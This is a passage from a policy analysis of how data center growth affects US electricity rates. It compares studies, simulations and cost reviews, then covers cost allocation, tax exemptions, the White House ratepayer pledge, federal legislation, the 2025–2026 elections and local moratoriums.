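Some other cause probably explains much of the increase. These counties may already have been growing, which the authors acknowledge they can't rule out, or one data center may have attracted others.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, make the same criticism of the Georgia Tech design. They use two instruments to predict data center growth in each county. One combines the county's distance to long-haul fiber with data center growth in China. The other combines the county's share of the nation's urban college population in 1980 with growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. A county can't influence data center revenue in China, so they treat that growth as independent of local conditions.

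They find that higher data center revenue was associated with higher electricity prices between 1995 and 2020. They treat the coefficient, 0.009, as roughly a percentage change, which would mean that prices rise 0.9% when a county's cumulative data center revenue is multiplied by 2.7.

The effect may be larger than that. The paper gives the average price change across all counties over those 25 years as 0.038, but national prices rose by more than half. The authors use a mathematical transformation that approximates percentage changes only when the numbers are large. If they entered prices in dollars per kWh, 0.038 means 3.8 cents, close to the actual national increase, and 0.009 means 0.9 cents.

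The effect disappears in comparisons between counties in the same state, where the coefficient drops to 0.001 and is no longer statistically significant. One explanation is that the first result mostly reflects expensive states, such as California and New York, that also have many data centers. Another is that utilities spread the cost across a whole state, so a comparison within the state can't detect it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues use a new instrument based on old fiber routes and access points, and again find higher electricity prices, which "emerge later" than the other effects.

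*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) finds that a region's generating capacity responds about three years after new data centers open. A study that follows prices for only three years may therefore end before the cost of the new plants reaches rates. The prices it records may also reflect a temporary shortage that the new plants later relieve.

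### Comparing payments with costs

Other researchers compare what data centers pay with what they cost to serve, instead of using statistics. E3 did this for Amazon data centers at four utilities, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, in a study that Amazon funded. Each site paid at least its added cost, and the average surplus was $3.4 million a year. Spread over 10 TWh of other customers' use, that would save a household about 31 cents a month.

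E3's projection to 2030 treats each Amazon site in isolation and doesn't model how the sites change regional supply and demand. It covers the first two rows of the table at the start of this section but not the third.

E3 also studied Virginia for the legislature's audit commission in 2024. It found that data centers were paying their share but warned that strong growth was unlikely to lower rates in the near term.

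The E3 review that found no evidence of a subsidy covers 11 studies. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, paid for the review and read it before publication. The conclusion is accurate if a subsidy means paying less than the cost of service, and E3 acknowledges that few studies exist and that many show only correlation. But a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that data centers have not raised anyone's bill. In the same review, E3 attributes about half of the 2025 jump in PJM's capacity price to demand growth, mostly from data centers. That comes to roughly $6 billion of the increase in the auction's total cost. The market monitor's estimate is $9.3 billion, and even E3's lower figure is far larger than any surplus in the Amazon study.

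### Simulating the wholesale market

Simulations can estimate effects that haven't happened yet. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models which power plants run each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost, to estimate how data centers change wholesale prices.

A related article from the bank, which E3 summarizes, estimates that data centers could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation by 2030. If electricity makes up 1.5% of consumer spending, that would require electricity prices to rise about 3 to 9 percentage points faster a year. The estimate roughly doubles if construction of wind and solar farms slows sharply. It assumes that wholesale costs make up half of a bill, that they reach customers immediately, and that regulators do nothing new to protect households. It leaves out the cost of power lines and the savings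 from spreading existing costs over more sales.

Zhou and colleagues also include transmission. They start from 371 data center projects in Texas, each placed at its reported location, with a combined demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. Summer demand on the Texas grid now ranges from 35 to 85 GW. They use one model to find the cheapest mix of new plants, batteries and lines, and to calculate wholesale prices every three hours from May to October, with and without the data centers. They use a second model, with more detailed lines, to find which lines would overload if another failed and to estimate the cost of reinforcing them. They then divide that cost by demand at the four summer peaks, as Texas does.

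| Case, 2023 weather | Wholesale price | New transmission | Total increase | Household using 900 kWh a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.12 cents | 0.52 cents | 1.64 cents | $14.80 |
| New gas plants also beside data centers | 0.46 cents | 0.45 cents | 0.92 cents | $8.30 |
| As in the first case, but data centers pay none of the transmission cost | 1.12 cents | 0.75 cents | 1.87 cents | $16.80 |

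In the first case, 68% of the increase comes from wholesale prices. Making data centers pay for every new line would remove the 0.52 cents but leave the 1.12 cents from wholesale prices. Data centers that switch off during the four peaks would lead to something close to the third case, so the Texas commission's review of its method matters. But where developers can build gas plants affects households more than how the commission divides transmission costs.

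The wholesale increase does not depend much on how many of the announced projects developers build. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the increase is still 0.67 cents, or 60% of the increase with all of it. This is probably because the first few gigawatts use up the cheap surplus that keeps Texas prices low.

This simulation covers one possible future and leaves out winter, and its results depend heavily on the assumptions. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the simulation uses. When it includes the way Texas actually raises prices as reserves run low, the wholesale part falls to 0.81 cents for 2023 but rises to between 2.34 and 2.89 cents for the other four years. The detailed model uses an artificial network that resembles the Texas grid, and some lines remain overloaded after the reinforcement.

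The two models also produce different transmission costs. The planning model adds lines that cost $0.14 billion a year, while the detailed model adds lines that cost $2.7 billion. The analysis includes the larger figure in households' costs but doesn't recalculate wholesale prices for the stronger grid, where prices might be lower.

The paper also divides only the cost of new lines. Data centers would pay about 30% of it, or $0.8 billion, and other customers about $1.9 billion. But Texas divides the cost of its existing lines the same way, so data centers would take over about 30% of that too. If the existing lines cost $4 billion a year, other customers would save $1.2 billion, nearly two-thirds of what they would pay for the new ones. Counting this saving would offset most of the transmission increase but wouldn't change the wholesale increase.

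Households with fixed-price contracts wouldn't see the higher cost at first. In the model, a retailer's average cost of buying power rises from $36.50 to $48.10 per MWh, and the retailer absorbs the difference until the contracts end. Anyone who checks bills in the first year or two could miss the increase. The authors work at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and the Energy Department funded the laboratory's share of the work.

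### How much of the disagreement is real

The table shows what each study measures.

| Study | Period | Region | Costs covered | Effect on other customers | Authors or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 2019–2025 | States | All, through average prices | Lower real prices where demand grew, except in PJM | Federal laboratory |
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | States | All costs in household rates | 0.4% lower for 10% more data center capacity | Two of three authors at EPRI |
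| Georgia Tech | 2010–2024 | Counties, mainly with small utilities | All, through average prices | 3.6% higher for households | University |
| Alvarez and colleagues | 1995–2020 | Counties | All, through average prices | Higher, but about zero within states | Universities |
| E3's Amazon study | 2025, projected to 2030 | Four utilities | Added cost of serving each site | $3.4 million surplus per site | Amazon |
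| Dallas Fed article | To 2030 | United States | Wholesale energy | 0.04 to 0.13 points more inflation | Federal Reserve |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2030 | Texas, May to October | Wholesale energy and new transmission | 1.64 cents per kWh higher | Energy Department, in part |

The sharpest contrast, between Watten and Zhou, comes mostly from differences in scale and period. Watten and colleagues study ten years in which developers added 21.3 GW of data centers across the country and most regions had spare capacity. Zhou and colleagues simulate adding nearly twice as much in a single state by 2030, on a grid that has to expand quickly.

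The two papers' findings are also closer than their headlines suggest. Watten and colleagues estimate that new power costs less than the average retail price almost everywhere. In Zhou's simulation, the wholesale price after the expansion is 3.8 cents per kWh, far below the 17.30 cents an average household pays.

A utility that owns its plants averages the cost of new power with the cost of power from its old plants, while a market raises the price of old plants' power too. Watten and colleagues note in their appendix that a large increase in demand can raise the cost of all power that isn't under contract. In the first section's example, the data center lowered the average rate by 0.2 cents per kWh. A wholesale price increase of 0.2 cents per kWh would cancel that saving for a utility that buys all its power. Zhou's wholesale price increase is more than five times as large.

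Studies of past rates conflict. Watten and colleagues find lower household rates for years in which the Georgia Tech study finds higher ones. Neither has a fully convincing way to separate the effect of data centers from the reasons developers chose those places. Watten's year-to-year estimate and Alvarez's comparison within states avoid some of the problems in each paper's main result, and both are close to zero. Data centers most likely had little effect on most households' rates before 2025, though they raised rates in some places and lowered them in others.

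There is also disagreement about how long the current shortage will last. Gas turbines now cost about 60% more than they used to, according to figures Watten and colleagues cite. They think a state can avoid most of the price increase by delaying connections or charging the temporary extra cost to data centers. A commission can do that when its utility owns the plant but not when a regional market sets the price, so their argument is less reassuring in PJM than in Georgia.

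### What a commission should collect

A commission can find out what happened in its own state without a national regression, using the figures for the table at the start of this section. It can order its utilities to report most of those figures.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The utility's plan without the data centers, filed before the commission approves any plant or line | What other customers would have paid anyway |
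| The cost and opening date of everything the utility builds for large loads, with customers' payments and refunds | The cost of serving them |
| Large loads' contracted demand, actual peak, demand when the system peaks, and payments each month | Whether they arrived on schedule and covered their cost |
| How much of other customers' power the utility owns, has under fixed-price contract or buys on the market | How exposed those customers are to higher prices |
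| An estimate of regional prices with and without data centers, from the grid operator or market monitor | The increase that doesn't appear in the utility's accounts |
| The utility's earnings between rate cases | Whether shareholders kept any surplus |

The first record matters most because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Suppose data centers lead a utility to build a $500 million plant in 2028 instead of 2032. Customers owe about $200 million over the four additional years. If the commission has the original plan on file, it can charge that amount to the data centers. Without that plan, the utility can say it always intended to build in 2028, and the data centers' owners will have the same reason to agree.

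If a customer class has ten members, its monthly total reveals little about any one contract. If it has only one or two, the commission can publish just the net result and show consumer advocates the rest under a protective agreement.

The records should begin about three years before the first large data center opens, to show how rates were already changing. They should continue for at least five years afterwards, since construction, rate cases and fixed-price contracts delay the effect on bills.

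A single commission oversees too few utilities to separate the effect of data centers on rates from the effects of storms, fuel prices and other factors. E3 recommends state-by-state studies that compare prices before and after data centers grow. Those studies would be much more reliable if commissions reported the same figures in the same format, with large loads separate from other commercial and industrial customers. Federal data combine these groups, so Watten and colleagues had to estimate data centers' electricity use from their capacity. With separate figures for 2025 and later, researchers could test directly whether customers of utilities that buy power on a market paid more than customers of utilities that own their plants.

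## Who bears the increases and how voters and governments have responded

When data centers raise electricity costs, a household's share of the increase depends on where it lives, how its utility gets power and how much it earns. Voters and politicians respond mostly to total bills, which have also risen for other reasons.

### Who pays when costs shift

The increase in PJM's capacity price is the best-measured cost that data centers have imposed on other customers, and it reaches households far from any data center. Most of the region pays the same price per kW, so a family in Delaware pays as much as a family in northern Virginia. The Delaware family may end up paying more if its utility owns no power plants whose auction revenue could offset the charge.

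If all the data centers in the 2027/28 forecast open, they will account for about $9.50 of the $30 a month that the 3 kW household in the capacity market example pays. That is $38 a year for each kW of a customer's peak use.

| Customer | Demand at the peak | Added cost per year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household earning $25,000 | 2 kW | $76 | 0.30% |
| Household earning $25,000, poorly insulated home | 3 kW | $114 | 0.46% |
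| Household earning $150,000 | 4 kW | $152 | 0.10% |
| Small restaurant | 15 kW | $570 | |

The first household pays half as much as the richest one, but the payment takes up three times as large a share of its income. These figures use the actual auction price and the market monitor's estimate of what the price would have been without data centers. The household incomes and peak demands are assumptions.

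Evidence of hardship is harder to connect to data centers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a Consumer Reports survey in which about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electric bill had gone up, and one in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay it. Those answers cover bill increases from any cause. Counts of unpaid bills and disconnections would measure hardship more reliably, but they also rise after a hot summer or a storm surcharge.

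Many of the largest increases had little to do with data centers. Inflation-adjusted prices rose in 27 states and fell in 23 between 2019 and 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Prices rose the most in California, by 6.2 cents per kWh, or about $56 a month for a household using 900 kWh. That is nearly six times the $9.50 in the PJM example.

Households also have less influence over how a commission divides costs. Every state except Georgia, Idaho and Louisiana has a consumer advocate's office (Kury, 2026, *Data centers have already hiked electricity prices on the public*), and two of those three states have approved some of the largest plans to build power plants for data centers. Even where an advocate exists, it often has to represent all customers equally, so it can argue for lower total costs but not for moving costs from households to data centers. Maryland's office, however,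 represents residential customers specifically, and Florida's public counsel has fought Duke over what data centers should pay. Small businesses have their own advocate in Pennsylvania, but in many places they depend on the general office.

Some regulators have tried to direct money to the customers who need it most. The model tariff that Pennsylvania's commission proposed in November 2025 would have large loads contribute each year to the local utility's hardship fund, with a minimum based on their peak demand, according to *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026). Such a fund can help families that fall behind on their bills, but families that keep up by spending less on food would get help only if they apply and qualify.

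Utility shareholders bear a cost only when a commission or a settlement requires them to. If a commission disallows $100 million of a $1 billion plant, shareholders lose the $100 million and the return on it, and customers save $10.5 million in the first year. Michigan's order to DTE puts future shortfalls on shareholders, and Duke's promise in Florida does the same through 2027. PJM households are already paying the higher capacity price.

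### Local tax revenue and state exemptions

Data centers also pay taxes, and most of that money stays near the site. At the $40 million per MW used earlier, a 300 MW data center would cost $12 billion, with $3 billion for the building and $9 billion for the servers. A county with 100,000 households that taxes only the building, at 1% a year, would collect $30 million, or $300 per household. That is more than the $114 that the 3 kW household pays in higher capacity charges. A 3 kW household in the next county pays the same $114 but gets none of the tax revenue.

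State governments often give up part of the revenue. Wisconsin, for example, exempts data center operators and developers from sales tax. At a 5% rate, an exemption on the $9 billion of servers is worth $450 million, and it applies again when the owner replaces them. If the servers last five years, the state gives up $90 million a year, three times what the county collects.

The state loses that $90 million only if the data center would have come without the exemption. Legislators can't observe whether it would have, and developers have an incentive to say it wouldn't. States that compete for the same projects may also end up with roughly the same data centers and less tax revenue.

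State utility commissions usually leave out tax effects because they regulate electric bills, not taxes. A commission's finding that a data center raised or lowered rates therefore doesn't show whether residents benefited overall.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced a resolution that month describing their commitments. According to congress.wiki (2026), the companies agreed to accept separate rates and to pay for generation and delivery capacity whether or not they use the power.

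In July President Trump expanded the pledge to utilities and states. Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed by then, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. Trump said that electricity bills "will actually come down" as data centers sent their surplus power to the grid. Boak and Daly said it was unclear whether consumers would see real savings.

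The White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge is nonbinding. Although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026) says it "would require" data center operators to cover their electricity costs, a customer who thinks a company has broken the pledge has nowhere to complain. Its commitments become enforceable when they are written into a contract or a tariff.

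| Promise | What can enforce it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Accept separate rates | A large-load tariff or a special contract | A separate rate can be lower than the cost of service |
| Pay for capacity whether or not they use it | Minimum bills, exit fees and collateral | The last 15% to 20% of the bill, and plants that outlast the contract |
| Protect consumers from higher prices | Buying capacity for data centers separately | PJM's backstop, which still needs FERC's approval |

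Taken literally, the second promise requires more than most tariffs do. Under the earlier 500 MW contract, a data center that never opens owes 85% of its bill, or $76.5 million a year, while a company that kept the pledge would pay the full $90 million.

The evidence on whether companies are keeping their promises is so far indirect and mixed. Meta agreed to cover $331 million of Entergy's costs in Louisiana, but only after the commission's consultant disputed Entergy's reasons for buying Cottonwood. Microsoft has kept open an appeal of Virginia's order on upfront payments and is contesting its transmission terms in Wisconsin. Neither dispute proves that Microsoft has broken its promise, since a company can contest a particular charge in good faith.

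Utilities' compliance with the pledge is easier to check because they write the tariffs. Duke signed while it was asking Florida's commission to let data centers pay existing business rates, which Duke's last cost study had found too low.

### Promises from OpenAI and Georgia Power

Companies have also made commitments for particular projects. In August 2026, Georgia Power announced that it would serve an OpenAI data center in Savannah needing about 3,200 MW, and said the deal would cut a typical customer's bill by $15 a month, according to Sanders (2026), *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*. The public copy of the contract is heavily redacted. The $15, like the $8.50 that Georgia Power promised in 2025, is "downward pressure", so bills could still rise, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026).

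Georgia Power valued its earlier promise of $8.50 a month at $556 million a year, so $15 a month is worth about $980 million a year. At 80% of its capacity, the data center would use 22.4 TWh a year. By this rough calculation, it would have to pay about 4.4 cents per kWh more than it costs to serve to keep the promise, while the average industrial customer in the United States pays 8.62 cents in total. If the $15 includes the earlier $8.50, the OpenAI deal has to supply only the other $6.50, or about 1.9 cents per kWh. Because the contract is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the $15 includes the $8.50, or whether the price is high enough in either case.

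On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked federal, state and local officials to write "clear rules" for the industry. Binding rules could help a company that intends to pay its share, because they would keep competitors from negotiating cheaper deals elsewhere.

### Bills in Congress

Congress began moving to write protections like the pledge's into law the same week in July that Trump expanded it, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026). Uncertainty over whether FERC has authority over the connection of retail customers has held the agency back. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Savings Act of 2026*, sponsored by Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, would give it jurisdiction over connecting loads of 150 MW or more to interstate transmission lines. FERC would have a year to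 write a rule for every transmission-owning utility, including those in the Southeast that its June orders didn't reach. Most of Texas would stay exempt.

The bill's 150 MW threshold is three times the one in FERC's order to PJM, so the bill would not cover a 100 MW data center. But the bill closes two gaps that have caused problems in state tariffs by combining the demand of neighboring sites under common ownership and by not subtracting on-site generation.

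The bill divides costs into three groups:

- The customer pays 100% of the cost of its own connection and of any equipment built only for its use.
- The customer also pays for network upgrades, but receives credits for them against its later transmission charges.
- The cost of regional lines stays divided as it is now, though a data center may volunteer to pay for part of one.

The credits matter most for other customers. The 200 MW data center in the Maryland example needs $232 million of transmission and pays about $21 million a year in transmission charges. Suppose $200 million of the $232 million is for network upgrades. If FERC follows its standard rules for power plants, the data center pays the $200 million upfront, then pays no transmission charges for about nine and a half years, ignoring interest. As the utility grants the credits, the cost moves into the rates everyone pays. If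 the data center leaves after three years, the utility keeps the remaining $137 million, which protects other customers well. If it stays, other customers eventually bear about the same share as they do today.

The Energy Department's 2025 proposal would have made the data center bear the $200 million cost permanently. Heinrich's bill doesn't require that, but it lets FERC adapt its standard rules for large loads, so FERC could still reach a similar result.

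The bill also requires utilities to disclose each project's costs to the customer, the state commission and FERC. It doesn't require disclosure to consumer advocates. FERC went further in its June order to PJM by asking for public disclosure. The bill doesn't address capacity prices.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and several prominent Democrats campaigned on making data center operators bear more of their costs (Edwards 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). President Trump, who has championed the industry, can veto their bills. Both parties say they want data centers to cover their own costs, so a bill on costs is more likely to become law than one that restricts construction.

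### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Georgia is the clearest case of voters responding to electricity bills, because it elects its utility commissioners. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the commission, then all Republican, approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill. Much of the increase covered costs unrelated to data centers, including the Vogtle nuclear plant. In November 2025, Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson defeated two Republican incumbents.

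A year later Hubbard won a full six-year term and another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, won an open seat, giving Democrats three of the five seats from January. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races, and pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million supporting Edwards's opponent. Republicans lost their majority even though Georgia Power had frozen its basic rates and then lowered bills that summer.

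Hubbard wants to start with hearings on why bills are high and how to lower them. The new majority can't easily undo the 9,885 MW expansion the old one approved, but it can examine what Georgia Power spends on those plants and what data centers pay for them. Kristin Phillips, an Emory University professor who studies the commission, told Grist to expect quick changes in the commission's decisions, though perhaps not in people's bills.

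Electricity costs were also prominent in the two governors' races of 2025. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. A New Jersey governor can influence what the state's utilities charge for their wires but can't freeze PJM's capacity price. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger said data centers should pay their fair share. Both Democrats won by more than ten percentage points.

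In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, cites a count by the Data Center Watch project in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor support tighter regulation of data centers and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one.

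### Whether electricity bills moved votes

In the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their community, including majorities of both parties. It is much less clear how many people changed their vote because of data centers, since the answer depends on what pollsters ask.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in the vote | 56% |
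| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, direct question | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, after first asking whether they had any influence | The same | 33% |
| TrueDot, list of issues | Data centers were the most important issue | 3% |

In a survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot randomly assigned people to one of the two versions of the influence question. Lundry, who describes the experiment, attributes the 24-point gap to wording alone, because people asked how much an issue mattered tend to give it some credit. The exit polls probably overstate the effect for the same reason. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but the random assignment makes the gap hard to dismiss.

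Comparisons of candidates are less informative. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters" on its AI scorecard. But Republicans in Congress generally favor data centers, so most of the party's losers in a bad year would be boosters anyway. It would be more useful to compare them with Republicans who won in similar districts. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in a poll commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power, but a party can have an advantage on an issue that changes few votes.

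Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges this and suggests that the issue no longer set the candidates apart once Republicans had also turned against data centers. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the issue, but neither explanation shows that the ads worked.

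Some people oppose data centers for reasons other than electric bills. Higher bills were the most common worry in TrueDot's survey, but only 23% chose them, while 15% chose harms from AI and 15% chose strain on the grid. When researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The new agriculture commissioner in Texas credits his victory partly to ranchers' fears about water.

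Georgia's 2025 utility commission races are better evidence of how voters responded to the increases than the 2026 midterms. They were the only statewide races on the ballot that year, and the winners' main job is to regulate utilities. In 2026 Democrats won nearly everywhere, for many reasons. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Electricity prices probably added to anger about the cost of living, which 89% of voters in NBC's exit poll called a crucial or major factor. No poll shows how much data centers contributed to that anger.

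### Moratoriums and the industry's case against them

Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, in ten states. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Fourteen were bans on data centers above a certain size, mostly 25 MW, and seven were moratoriums or pauses in Maine towns. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four rezonings although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Perry, Ohio, took a milder approach and will require a large data center that seeks a tax break to post a bond first.

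States may go further. Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals. In Wisconsin, Governor-elect David Crowley endorsed a moratorium and an end to the sales tax exemption after his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue. His party will control the legislature. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity, according to Hashim.

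Dan Diorio of the industry's Data Center Coalition warns that communities with moratoriums could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies, and says data centers encourage investment in American manufacturing. The warning about local revenue is sound, as the county in the earlier example would give up $30 million a year. The manufacturing argument is weaker against a town's ban, because the developer can usually build elsewhere in the country, but it is stronger if many large states act at once.

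A ban also does less to hold down electric bills than its supporters may expect, because a data center that an Ohio town turns away still raises Ohio's capacity price if it opens elsewhere in PJM.

Even a broad pause might not lower prices quickly. PJM's auction for 2027/28 included about 13,000 MW of demand from unbuilt data centers, and the auction fell more than 6,600 MW short of the requirement. Removing 45% of those data centers would have cut demand by about 5,900 MW, but PJM would still have been short and the price would probably have stayed at its cap. The region would have been less likely to run out of power, but households would have paid about the same.

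A moratorium can also leave other customers paying for equipment that a utility has already built for a data center. For each $1 billion of plants and lines that enters service a year before the data center does, that year costs about $105 million, and other customers pay it unless the contract's minimum charges have begun. A utility's contract should therefore say whether a moratorium excuses the data center from those charges. If the data center is excused, a town's vote to stop it could raise bills across the utility's territory.

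Where the grid has little spare capacity, though, a pause on new data centers gives a state time to adopt a tariff, change how it divides costs among customers and let construction catch up with demand. California has ordered its utility commission to report by January 1, 2027, on whether data centers are shifting costs to other customers. A moratorium that ends when a state finishes such work protects households better than a permanent ban in one town.
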